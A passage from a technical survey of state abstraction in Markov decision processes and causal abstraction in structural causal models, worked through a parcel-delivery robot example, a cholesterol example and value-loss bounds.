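3. Since $V_n$ is constant on each cell, we can group the terms of the sum by cell. The total probability of each cell is given by $U$, so the action is worth $\bar R(\alpha(c), g_c(a)) + \gamma \sum_{x'} U(x' \mid \alpha(c), g_c(a))\, \bar V_n(x')$. This is exactly what the abstract action $g_c(a)$ is worth in $\alpha(c)$.
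4. The lifted policy gives the concrete versions of $b$ the same total probability as the abstract policy gives $b$. Averaging over actions therefore gives the same result in both systems, and the values agree for $n + 1$ steps.
5. As $n$ grows, discounting shrinks the contribution of the remaining rewards to zero, so the full returns agree too.

For the best achievable value, step 4 uses the maximum over actions instead of the average. The maximum is the same in both systems because every abstract action has a concrete version. The concrete maximum is over all policies, including those that treat members of a cell differently, so an optimal abstract policy remains optimal after lifting.

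### Five criteria

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, 2006) organised earlier work on state abstraction into five criteria. Each specifies what concrete states must have in common to share a cell. Several use the value of an *action*, the expected return from taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. The *optimal* value assumes that all later choices are optimal.

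Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise the guarantees for planning in the abstract system and for *Q-learning*. A Q-learning program keeps an estimate of each action's value in each abstract state. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its highest estimate for the next state.

| Criterion | What merged states share | Is the best abstract plan optimal in the concrete task? | Does Q-learning lead to an optimal policy? |
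| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Rewards and probabilities of entering each cell, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| All values | The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal values | The optimal value of every action | Yes | Yes |
| Best action and value | A best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle |
| Best action | A best action | Not always | Not always |

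*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) points out that the model criterion is the same as stochastic bisimulation. An abstraction that meets one criterion also meets all those below it in the table, provided that "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike. The model criterion allows us to ignore the vase, but a robot that uses "careful" when the vase is intact and "wait" when it is broken gets different proxy returns in the two cases.

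The parcel task can illustrate most of these differences. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal values of "careful", "fast" and "wait", in that order, are:

| Parcel | Vase | Under the proxy reward | Under the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| shelf | intact | 9, 10, 9.5 | 9, −10, 8.6 |
| shelf | broken | 9, 10, 9.5 | −11, −10, −10.5 |
| robot | intact | 10, 9, 9 | 10, 9, 9 |
| robot | broken | 10, 9, 9 | −10, −11, −11 |
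| dock | intact | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10 |
| dock | broken | 10, 10, 10 | −10, −10, −10 |

An abstraction that meets the all-values criterion but not the model criterion can evaluate policies but may make wrong predictions. Suppose parcels leave the dock for one of two towns, and the reward is the same in both towns whatever anyone does there. Parcels bound for different towns then have equal values under every policy, so they can share an abstract state, but the abstract system cannot predict which town a parcel will reach.

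Now suppose the courier can also drop the parcel, with a penalty of 5 in one town and 1 in the other. An optimal courier never drops it, so the optimal values at the dock are still equal. The abstraction meets the optimal-values criterion, but it gives wrong values for a courier who sometimes drops the parcel. Anyone who wants to evaluate an existing policy, not just find the best one, therefore needs a stricter criterion.

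Under the best-action-and-value criterion, the abstract system can also give wrong values for actions that are not best. With the proxy reward and no dock reader, the robot and the dock share a cell. "Careful" is a best action in both states, worth 10 in each, while "wait" is worth 9 on the robot and 10 at the dock. With any weights that include both states, the best abstract plan is to use "fast" if the shelf reader picks up the tag and "careful" otherwise. This plan is optimal, even though the robot never detects that the parcel has arrived. A Q-learning program moves its estimate for "wait" towards 9 or 10, depending on where the parcel is. If the robot's behaviour keeps changing, so does the mix of the two cases, and the estimate may never settle. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning converges if the robot's behaviour during learning is fixed.

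Merging states that share only a best action can lead a planner to a bad plan. Suppose the reward is the true one, but the record shows the vase's condition only while the parcel is on the shelf. Merged states still share a best action, because "careful" is best on the robot and all actions are equally good at the dock. But if the planner gives intact and broken vases equal weight within each merged cell, the average reward at the dock is 0. Delivering the parcel then appears to be worth nothing, while leaving it on the shelf next to an intact vase earns 0.5 per step, which adds up to 5. The best abstract plan is therefore to wait forever, although "careful" is actually worth 9.

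In this example, the record contains enough information to express the optimal policy, but the planner does not find that policy. Abel lists the loss for this criterion as zero because a good policy exists on the abstract states, and warns that the existence of such a policy is necessary but not sufficient for learning good behaviour. Walsh and colleagues suggest that policy search, which compares whole policies, may still work.

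Weaker criteria allow smaller abstractions. Walsh and colleagues describe a grid world with four variables: two coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action gives a lower reward for some colours than for others, but it is never the best action. The optimal-values criterion keeps the colour and both coordinates, and the best-action-and-value criterion keeps only the coordinates. The best-action criterion keeps a single coordinate, and planning with that coordinate alone fails. Checking any of these three criteria requires optimal values or actions, which people usually want the abstraction to help them find. Walsh and colleagues therefore solve a sample of related tasks, keep every variable that matters in at least one of them, and use the result for new tasks. The guarantees require a large sample, because a small one may miss a variable that matters only in rare tasks.

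### When states are only nearly alike

Exact equality is rare. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, allow states to share a cell if the optimal value of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that using the best abstract policy in the concrete task loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1 - \gamma)^2}$$

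compared with the optimal policy. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2, while the highest possible value is 10. The proof shows how such a small tolerance can lead to such a large loss:

1. The abstract value of an action differs from its concrete value by at most $\varepsilon / (1 - \gamma) = 0.1$.
2. One action may look 0.1 too good and another 0.1 too bad, so choosing the action that looks best can cost 0.2.
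3. The policy may make this mistake at every step, for a total of $0.2 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 2$.

The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(1 - \gamma)/2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives a bound of 200, twice the highest possible value.

Abel and colleagues also consider merging states with similar models, meaning that their rewards and their probabilities of entering each cell differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For a task with $|S|$ concrete states, their bound is $2\varepsilon(1 + \gamma(|S| - 1))/(1 - \gamma)^3$. At the same settings this is at least 20, so it guarantees nothing. The bound grows with the number of states because small differences across many cells can add up to a large one.

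Ravindran and Barto avoid this by limiting the total difference. They define the abstract rewards and probabilities as weighted averages over each cell. Let $K_r$ be the largest gap between a concrete reward and its average, $K_p$ the largest gap in transition probabilities, summed over all cells, and $\delta$ the range of the abstract rewards. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1 - \gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma} \cdot \frac{\delta K_p}{2}\right).$$

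With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 1$, a reward gap of 0.01 alone gives 0.2, and adding a transition gap of 0.01 raises this to 1.1. Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, also argue for summing the differences. They prove that finding the smallest approximately equivalent process is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

These bounds cover the worst case, and the actual loss may be zero. Ravindran and Barto give the example of two moves in the symmetric grid that succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8. Averaging these probabilities gives $K_p = 0.1$, and with matching rewards and $\delta = 1$ the bound is 9 out of 10. But the best action depends only on the order of the actions' values, and moving towards the goal may still be best from both squares.

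Abel and colleagues found something similar in experiments with $\gamma = 0.95$. In a taxi task, tolerances between 0.02 and 0.025 reduced the number of states without any loss of value, although at 0.025 the bound on the loss is already 20, the highest possible value. Above 0.025, performance fell sharply because the merged states no longer contained the information the taxi needed to reach its goal, which was its only source of reward. In a randomly generated task, which had many near-optimal policies, performance declined gradually.

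### The test applied to the parcel

Suppose a designer wants to leave the vase out of the state and keep only the parcel's position. The commuting condition holds and the proxy reward is constant on cells, so this abstraction is an exact homomorphism for the proxy reward. No policy that depends on the vase can achieve a higher proxy return than the best policy that does not.

The same map is not a homomorphism for the true reward, which varies within every cell. It fails even the weakest of the five criteria, since the best action on the shelf is "careful" if the vase is intact and "fast" if it is broken. Dean and Givan's algorithm reaches the same result. Grouping states by the proxy rewards of their three actions gives three cells, one for each position, and none needs splitting. Grouping by the true rewards immediately puts each of the six states in its own cell.

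Ravindran and Barto's *SMDP Homomorphisms* describes a quicker method for tasks whose states consist of several variables. The method keeps every variable that directly affects the reward, then every variable that affects those, and so on. It can then drop the rest. With the proxy reward, it keeps only the parcel's position, which depends only on the earlier position and the action. The true reward depends directly on the vase, so the method keeps the vase variable when it uses that reward.

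The parcel moves and the vase behaves in the same way in both cases, so only the choice of reward determines whether the vase counts as an irrelevant detail. The test can show that an abstraction keeps everything that affects the supplied reward, but not that this reward is the right one. A designer who has forgotten the vase will supply the proxy, and the abstraction can then pass the test perfectly even if the resulting plan breaks the vase. Value-loss bounds have the same limit because they measure loss in the supplied reward. For the proxy, the bound is exactly 0, even though the optimal policy for the proxy loses 19 in true value when the parcel starts on the shelf beside an intact vase.

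### Weaker conditions and adjustable detail

*Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the homomorphism conditions by letting each abstract state stand for a fixed mix of concrete states. One step from such a mix must lead to a combination of these mixes. The value of an abstract state is then the average value of the concrete states in its mix. If this condition holds for every concrete policy, an optimal abstract policy corresponds to an optimal concrete one.

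That conclusion requires the mixes to include every concrete state. If the mixes in the parcel task contain only broken vases, the condition holds even for the true reward, because a broken vase stays broken. The best abstract action on the shelf is then "fast", which is wrong if the vase is intact. If the mixes contain both intact and broken vases, the condition fails, because "fast" always leads to a broken one.

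*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) relaxes the requirement that each abstract step match one concrete step. In this framework, a concrete policy that runs until it leaves the current cell can carry out an abstract action. An abstraction is *realizable* if each abstract action has one such policy that, from every state where the cell can be entered, collects nearly as much reward inside the cell as the abstract system predicts and reaches each neighbouring cell with nearly the predicted probability, discounted for the time taken.

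Let $\alpha$ now be the tolerance for rewards and $\beta$ the tolerance for exits, $n$ the number of abstract states, and $\bar\gamma$ the abstract discount factor. The value obtained in the concrete task falls short of the abstract prediction by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{(1 - \gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta n}{(1 - \gamma)^2(1 - \bar\gamma)}.$$

Exits have to match much more closely than rewards. With both discount factors at 0.9 and three abstract states, a tolerance of 0.01 contributes 1 for rewards but 30 for exits, which is three times the highest possible value.

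Realizability alone is not enough, because an abstract system that predicts no reward would satisfy it. Cipollone and colleagues therefore also require the abstraction to be *admissible*, meaning that for every way of leaving or staying in a cell, some abstract action is modeled as at least as good. The two conditions resemble soundness and completeness for logical theories, because what the abstract system predicts can be achieved in the concrete task, and every good plan is represented in the abstract system. Together they guarantee a near-optimal policy whose loss is at most the bound above. Every homomorphism meets both conditions exactly, but some abstractions that meet them are not homomorphisms.

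The parcel task provides an example if the parcel always starts on the shelf. Under the proxy reward, the dock reader alone is enough, with two abstract actions. "Deliver" earns 1 and leads to the dock, and "wait" earns 0.5 per step. This abstraction is not a homomorphism, because waiting earns nothing once the parcel is on the robot. But the parcel is never on the robot when it enters the cell $d = 0$, so only what is possible from the shelf matters.

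If the designer supplies the true reward, an abstraction based on the dock reader alone still cannot satisfy the weaker conditions together, because the parcel can arrive at the dock with the vase intact or broken. Exact realizability requires the abstract return to be no higher than the return with a broken vase, while admissibility requires it to be at least the return with an intact vase. Cipollone and colleagues also provide a learning algorithm that lowers abstract rewards when they prove too high, but it cannot change the abstraction map, so it could not add the vase to the description.

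*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) lets the level of detail vary continuously. The method draws on rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of compressing data with some loss. The *rate* is the amount of information that the abstract states and actions retain about the concrete ones, and the *distortion* measures how much the states and actions that are grouped together differ in their rewards and in where they lead. The method minimises the rate plus a constant times the average distortion, so a larger constant gives a more detailed abstraction. If the map is deterministic and the distortion is zero, the result is an exact homomorphism.

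Rosas also bounds the error in the estimated optimal values by $1/(1 - \gamma)$ times the sum of two terms. One measures how far the program is from solving the abstract problem, and the other measures how much the abstraction distorts the task. Once the first falls below the second, further work on the abstract problem helps little, so the program switches to a finer abstraction. In tests on small tasks, Rosas obtained near-optimal performance while substantially compressing both states and actions.

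In the parcel task, ignoring the vase causes no distortion under the proxy reward, so the vase need not be recorded even at the most detailed setting. Ignoring it does cause distortion under the true reward, but the average distortion depends on how often each state and action occurs in the data. If broken vases are rare, they add little to the average, however much each one matters. Rosas gives conditions under which the average still limits the worst-case distortion.

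## Causal abstraction: agreement under intervention

A Markov decision process has a fixed set of actions, and an abstraction of it has to be accurate only about those. But people often want to know what would happen if someone intervened to set another quantity, such as a price or a patient's cholesterol. Causal models predict the effects of such interventions, and researchers have worked out conditions under which a simple causal model makes the same predictions as a detailed one.

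### Structural causal models

A *structural causal model* contains *exogenous* variables, whose values come from outside the model, and *endogenous* variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. A *context* assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable. An *intervention* replaces the equations of one or more variables with constants and leaves the other equations unchanged.

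Suppose a computer sends the customer a notice when the parcel reaches the dock. Let $U = 1$ if the robot makes the delivery, $D = 1$ if the parcel is at the dock and $N = 1$ if the customer has a notice. Here are two models:

- the correct one, with $D = U$ and $N = D$;
- a mistaken one, with $N = U$ and $D = N$.

In both models, $D$ and $N$ always equal $U$, so observation alone cannot distinguish the models. If the robot makes no delivery and someone sends a notice by hand, an intervention written $\mathrm{do}(N = 1)$, the correct model gives $D = 0$ and the mistaken one gives $D = 1$. A planner that relied on the mistaken model would send notices instead of delivering parcels. An abstract model used to guide action must therefore match the concrete one under interventions as well as in observational data.

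*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) describes Judea Pearl's three levels of causal query, from lowest to highest: observing, acting and imagining. An example of observing is "Is the parcel at the dock, given that the customer has a notice?" An example of acting is "Would sending a notice bring the parcel to the dock?" An example of imagining is "The vase broke; would it have survived if the robot had used 'careful'?" A model that can answer queries at one level can also answer those at the levels below, but in general not those above.

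### Exact transformation

Later work builds on a definition by Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. The designer lists the allowed interventions in each model. An abstraction map, which this literature calls $\tau$, sends each setting of the concrete variables to a setting of the abstract ones, and a map $\omega$ sends each allowed concrete intervention to an allowed abstract one. If the contexts have probabilities, every intervention $i$ produces a probability distribution over settings, $P_i$ in the concrete model and $Q_i$ in the abstract one. The abstract model is an *exact transformation* of the concrete one if

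$$\tau(P_i) = Q_{\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed concrete intervention } i,$$

where $\tau(P_i)$ gives each abstract setting the total probability of its cell. This is the commuting condition with interventions in place of actions.

The map $\omega$ must meet two further conditions. First, every allowed abstract intervention must correspond to at least one concrete intervention, so that someone could carry it out. Second, the map must preserve order. If one intervention does everything another does and sets further variables too, the same must be true of their abstract counterparts. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate the ordering with a room lit by two bulbs, where a person can remove one bulb and then the other.

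The list of allowed interventions matters because many concrete interventions have no abstract counterpart. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The abstract model records only the number of votes in favour from each group and which side won. If the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, the abstract model can be an exact transformation of the concrete one. An intervention that makes the third voter vote in favour would have no clear counterpart, because the abstract model has no variable for a single voter.

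### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues give a historical example of what can go wrong. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that a higher total led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the use of total cholesterol as a variable, since it is the sum of LDL and HDL. According to the consensus they cite, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it.

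Suppose that, in arbitrary units, risk = 2 LDL − HDL. A total of 200 is then compatible with very different risks:

- with LDL at 150 and HDL at 50, the risk is 300 − 50 = 250;
- with both at 100, the risk is 200 − 100 = 100.

Setting total cholesterol to 200 therefore has no definite effect on risk. For a fixed total $T$, the risk is $3 \times \text{LDL} - T$, so it depends on how much of the total is LDL.

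Observational data could hide this. If everyone in a survey had three times as much LDL as HDL, the formula risk = 1.25 × total would fit perfectly. For a person with LDL at 150 and HDL at 50, it correctly gives a risk of 250. If a diet then raises the total by 40, the formula predicts a risk of 300. The actual risk rises to 330 if the diet adds the 40 to LDL, but falls to 210 if it adds the 40 to HDL.

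A sum or an average can work as a causal variable under the right conditions. Rubenstein and colleagues present an exact transformation that replaces many causes with their average and many effects with theirs, in a model where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes. It works if every cause has the same total weight across the effects. The cholesterol example has one effect, and LDL and HDL have weights of 2 and −1, so the condition fails. Combining the two warehouse racks failed for the same reason when robots emptied them at different rates.

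### Stronger definitions

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is too permissive and strengthen it step by step.

| Definition | New requirement | Bad case it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform transformation | The models agree for every distribution over contexts | Unrelated models that match in one chosen context |
| $\tau$-abstraction | $\tau$ determines which interventions correspond, and every abstract setting has a concrete counterpart | Mismatched interventions, and extra abstract states that behave arbitrarily |
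| Strong $\tau$-abstraction | Every intervention with a counterpart counts, and every abstract intervention has one | Agreement that depends on a selective list of interventions |
| Constructive abstraction | Each abstract variable summarises its own group of concrete variables | Abstract variables that draw on the same concrete variable |

**Unrelated models.** Take a model of the weather and a model of parcel delivery. Allow no intervention except doing nothing, and give one context in each model probability 1, so that each has a single possible outcome. If $\tau$ sends every weather state to the one parcel outcome, the parcel model is an exact transformation of the weather model, and the reverse works just as well. A *uniform transformation* has to work for every distribution over the concrete contexts. Beckers and Halpern prove that this is equivalent to having a map $\tau_U$ from concrete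 to abstract contexts such that

$$\tau(M(u, i)) = M'(\tau_U(u), \omega(i))$$

for every context $u$ and allowed intervention $i$, where $M$ and $M'$ give the outcomes in the concrete and abstract models. Probabilities no longer appear in the condition.

**Mismatched interventions.** Suppose a parcel's arrival ($D$) triggers a notice ($N$) in one model, while $D$ and $N$ are independent in another. Suppose also that the first model allows only interventions on $D$, and the second allows only interventions that set $D$ and $N$ to the same value. After any allowed intervention, $D$ and $N$ are equal in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about what causes the notice. The problem is that $\omega$ pairs "set $D$" with "set $D$ and $N$" even though $\tau$ leaves both variables unchanged.

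Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. A concrete intervention leaves a set of settings possible. It corresponds to an abstract intervention if $\tau$ maps this set exactly onto the settings that the abstract intervention leaves possible. If no abstract intervention meets this condition, the concrete one has no counterpart. For example, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 corresponds to setting the total to 200, but setting LDL alone to 150 has no counterpart, because the total could still be anything from 150 upwards. In the related framework of *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), a single map likewise determines how both states and the effects of interventions carry over.

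A $\tau$-abstraction requires $\tau$ to be *surjective*, which means that every abstract setting is the image of some concrete one. Without this requirement, the abstract model could behave arbitrarily in settings that have no concrete counterpart. For example, we can add a switch to any model so that the new model behaves like the old one when the switch is on and in any way at all when it is off. If $\tau$ sends every old setting to the same setting with the switch on, the new model is a uniform transformation of the old one.

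This requirement excludes some meaningless states, but which ones it excludes depends on how the designer writes the concrete model. If the parcel's position is one three-valued variable, no setting maps to the readings (1, 1), so an abstraction with two separate tag readings fails the test. The designer can fix this by combining the readings into one three-valued variable. But if the concrete model has separate variables for "parcel at the shelf" and "parcel at the dock", it formally has a setting in which both are true. In that case (1, 1) passes the test, although the equations never produce it without an intervention.

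A designer can still obtain a $\tau$-abstraction by leaving interventions that the abstract model can't represent correctly off the list of allowed interventions. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a mass, a velocity and a height, and an abstract model that records only its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone corresponds to doing nothing in the abstract model, because the velocity and height can still take any value, which leaves every pair of energies possible. Yet for an object with velocity 1 and height 1, raising the mass from 1 to 2 doubles both energies. The energy model is a $\tau$-abstraction if the only allowed intervention, apart from doing nothing, sets all three variables together. It isn't a *strong* $\tau$-abstraction, which must also handle interventions on mass alone.

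In a *constructive* abstraction, each abstract variable depends only on its own group of concrete variables, and the groups do not overlap. The abstraction to two energies is not constructive, because both energies depend on mass. The abstract model ignores any concrete variables that belong to no group. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common kind in practice, and conjecture that strong abstractions are always constructive under a few minor technical conditions.

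Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, give counterexamples in which two concepts correspond to slanted directions in a plane, so each concept depends on both coordinates. An intervention in Beckers and Halpern's sense fixes whole coordinates, so it cannot set one of these concepts and leave the other free. These cases therefore do not seem to meet the original definition of a strong abstraction.

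Slanted concepts are a practical problem in neural networks, where a concept is often spread over many artificial neurons that also carry other concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by allowing interventions that modify an equation instead of replacing it with a constant. In one example, a network stores two binary inputs in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinates back gives each input its own variable, and the usual definitions then apply.

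### The vase in a causal model

The parcel task shows how much the choice of definition matters. The robot starts at the shelf with one of three plans: wait, use "careful" twice, or use "fast". The plan determines the parcel's position, and the plan and the vase's initial condition determine whether the vase ends up broken.

If the model includes the proxy reward, leaving out the vase gives a constructive abstraction. An intervention that breaks the vase corresponds to doing nothing in the abstract model, which is correct because breaking the vase changes neither the position nor the proxy reward.

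If the model includes the true reward instead, breaking the vase by hand still corresponds to doing nothing, but it lowers the reward by 2. The abstraction is then neither strong nor constructive. It is still a $\tau$-abstraction if people can intervene only on the plan, because the abstract equation for the reward can subtract 2 whenever the plan is "fast". This model predicts the true reward of every plan without a variable for the vase.

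That stops working if the designer also uses one plan, "deliver", to stand for both doing "fast" and doing "careful" twice. From a shelf beside an intact vase, "deliver" can end with a true reward of 1 or −1, so it is ambiguous in the same way as "set total cholesterol to 200".

### Approximate abstraction

Exact agreement is rare in science. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses an earlier study of the climate pattern El Niño. The study used wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid of locations in the Pacific to learn one abstract variable for the winds and one for the temperatures. One value of the temperature variable matched what climate scientists call El Niño, but predictions from the abstract variables were only approximately right. The ideal gas law is another useful description that real gases obey only approximately.

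One can measure the error by comparing the two routes around the square. For each intervention, this means computing the distance between the abstract model's prediction and the abstraction of the concrete outcome. To combine these distances into one number, Beckers and colleagues take the maximum, while others average over a probability distribution on interventions, according to Geiger and colleagues.

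Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the concrete model adds two whole numbers and the abstract model rounds each down to a multiple of 10 before adding. For 12 and 25, the sum is 37, which rounds down to 30, and the abstract model also gives 10 + 20 = 30. For 17 and 25, the sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, but the abstract model still gives 30. The error is 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. If all last digits are equally likely, the error is 10 in 45 percent of cases, so the average error is 4.5 and the maximum is 10. If the numbers always ended in a digit from 0 to 4, the average would be 0.

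The choice of measure also affects which abstract model looks best. Suppose everyone's total cholesterol is 200. Of these people, 90 percent have an LDL of 150 and a risk of 250, and the other 10 percent have an LDL of 100 and a risk of 100.

| Predicted risk | Average error | Maximum error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 15 | 150 |
| 175 | 75 | 75 |

An average is suitable if interventions will keep occurring with the assumed frequencies. If a planner chooses the interventions, it may favour those assumed to be rare, so the maximum is safer.

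Schooltink and Zennaro also use a maximum, and they measure error separately for observation and intervention. In the survey where everyone had three times as much LDL as HDL, total cholesterol predicts risk with no error under observation but a large error under intervention.

People often simplify a model in several stages, so it matters how errors accumulate. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that if two successive transformations are exact, so is the combined one. In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) argue that approximate abstraction should have a similar property, with the errors of the individual steps bounding the error of the whole, and they construct a framework that has this property.

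### Is abstract interpretation a special case?

Geiger and colleagues write that abstract interpretation "can be understood as a special case of constructive causal abstraction", the case where the models have no loops and each abstract variable corresponds to a single concrete one. On their account, $\tau$ and its inverse are the abstraction and concretisation functions, which form a Galois connection, and the abstract and concrete steps are consistent because the diagram commutes.

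That diagram expresses an equation. If $\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)$ is the set of solutions of the concrete model's equations under intervention $i$, and $M'$ is the abstract model, it requires

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M'_{\omega(i)}).$$

In program analysis, an equation of this form defines completeness, while soundness requires only an inclusion. Comparing the two definitions suggests that, among sound analyses, only the complete ones have the form of causal abstractions, which is a narrower claim than the remark makes. This is an inference, not a published theorem.

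One of Geiger and colleagues' examples supports it. The concrete model has $X = 0$ and $Y = X + 2$, so $Y$ is 2. The abstraction merges the two possible values of $X$, 0 and 1, and leaves $Y$ unchanged. The abstract model they construct from this map has two solutions, one with $Y = 2$ and one with $Y = 3$. A program analyst would call the result sound, since it includes the true value. Geiger and colleagues conclude that it is not a constructive abstraction, because the two models' sets of solutions differ.

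The claim about inverses also depends on what values a variable takes. If the values are integers, the inverse of $\tau$ divides them into cells that do not overlap, which fits the sign domain but not intervals, since intervals can overlap. Intervals fit if the values are *sets* of integers and $\tau$ sends each set to its smallest enclosing interval. The inverse of $[-7, 7]$ is then a collection of many sets, including $\{-7, 7\}$ and $\{-7, 0, 7\}$, and the concretisation function returns the largest. The causal condition still amounts to completeness. If the model also has a variable for each intermediate result, every command has to be complete, because an intervention can set an intermediate result to any value.

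Giacobazzi and colleagues proved that every useful domain is incomplete for some program. Together with the comparison, this implies that if the values are sets, no useful domain provides an exact causal abstraction of every program.

A small causal error is not a substitute for soundness. Suppose a risk above 240 is dangerous, and a model predicts 235 for a total of 200. For the 90 percent of people whose risk is 250, the error is only 15, but the prediction is below the danger threshold. The answer "between 100 and 250" is much less precise, but it covers both groups and shows that the risk may exceed 240. One could define a causal version of soundness by replacing the equation with an inclusion, so that the abstract solutions include the abstraction of every concrete one. Geiger and colleagues' framework could express this, since it allows a model to have several solutions.

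### Lossy maps

Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, take a different approach to ambiguous interventions. Most definitions of causal abstraction assume an *abstract invariance condition*, which requires any two concrete values that share an abstract value to have the same effects on the other abstract variables. Total cholesterol violates this condition. Xia and Bareinboim point out that people usually take the condition for granted, that it is hard to check without knowing the true model, and that data compression methods violate it whenever the lost information matters later.

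In their main example, two insurance companies offer two cheap plans and one expensive plan, and the probability that a claim succeeds depends only on the plan.

| Plan | Share at company 1 | Share at company 2 | Probability that a claim succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap plan A | 40% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Cheap plan B | 10% | 40% | 0.1 |
| Expensive plan | 50% | 50% | 0.9 |

If an analyst merges the cheap plans, the intervention "choose a cheap plan" is ambiguous. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as a random choice between A and B, in the proportions each company offers them. At company 1, 80 percent of cheap plans are of type A, so the probability of success is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. At company 2, it is 0.26.

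They call the resulting model a *projected abstraction*. It represents the lost detail (whether the plan is A or B) as an exogenous variable. They give an algorithm that constructs the model from the concrete one, and prove that the model gives the correct answer to every query in the abstract language under this interpretation of interventions.

The lost detail also changes the causal structure. In the concrete model, the company has no effect on whether a claim succeeds once someone has chosen a plan. In the abstract model it still matters, since the probability of success is 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other. The abstract model's causal diagram therefore needs an arrow from the company to the success of the claim. Analysts who kept the old diagram could draw false conclusions even if their data were correct.

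These answers are averages over a cell, so they depend on behaviour, as the average reward of an abstract state does in the parcel task. If company 1 started offering the cheap plans in equal numbers, 0.74 would fall to 0.5, even though neither plan had changed.

### Abstraction relative to a set of queries

Xia and Bareinboim also define consistency for a single query, so an abstract model can be right about one causal effect and wrong about another. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, make the set of queries part of the general definition. They use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. A query takes inputs to outputs, and the models must satisfy

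$$Q_H \circ \tau_{\text{in}} = \tau_{\text{out}} \circ Q_L$$

for every matched pair of an abstract query $Q_H$ and a concrete query $Q_L$. This is the commuting condition applied to queries. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and consistency for a single query are all special cases, with different sets of queries.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish two ways of matching queries. A *downward* abstraction starts from a general abstract query, such as "how does risk respond to setting total cholesterol?", and assigns it a concrete one, such as "how does risk respond to setting LDL and HDL?". An *upward* abstraction starts from specific concrete interventions and can map many of them to the same abstract one. For example, setting LDL and HDL to 150 and 50, or to 100 and 100, maps to setting the total to 200. Researchers usually present causal abstraction in the upward form, but Lorenz and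 Tull consider the downward form more fundamental.

Lorenz and Tull also define a stricter, *mechanism-level* abstraction, in which each mechanism of the abstract model must match a combination of concrete mechanisms, whereas constructive abstraction compares only the results of interventions. They leave open how often typical abstractions meet the stricter condition. Englberger and Dhami had proposed a definition of this kind in 2025, which Lorenz and Tull regard as equivalent to theirs after a correction.

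Englberger and Dhami separate two reasons for merging values. The first, which is the usual requirement, is that the values have the same effects on later variables. LDL and HDL don't meet it. The second is that earlier variables affect the values only through the abstract variable. In a group of voters, for instance, advertisements might change how many members vote in favour but, for any given number, not which members do. Total cholesterol would qualify in this second way if diets affected the total but, for any given total, not the split between LDL and HDL. It would then correctly predict the effect of any diet on risk, but not the effect of a drug that changed the split. Zeigler and Weinberg relied on a similar assumption when they replaced three forms of an enzyme with their total.

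Schooltink and Zennaro extend abstraction to cases where no single detailed model covers the whole system. In their example, one model describes hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, and another describes wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. Each can be mapped into part of a coarser model of the ecosystem. They drop the requirement that every coarse variable have a counterpart in each detailed model, so hunting can have one in the first model alone. Each detailed model must still account for every value of the coarse variables it covers.

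## Abstractions that pass the test trivially

Definitions of causal abstraction take the abstraction map as given, but in practice someone has to choose it. Researchers who study neural networks often use a program to search for a map that makes a proposed abstraction pass. If the program may use any map, the search can succeed almost regardless of how the network works, so passing the test is very weak evidence that the abstraction is faithful.

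### Pebbles and rocks

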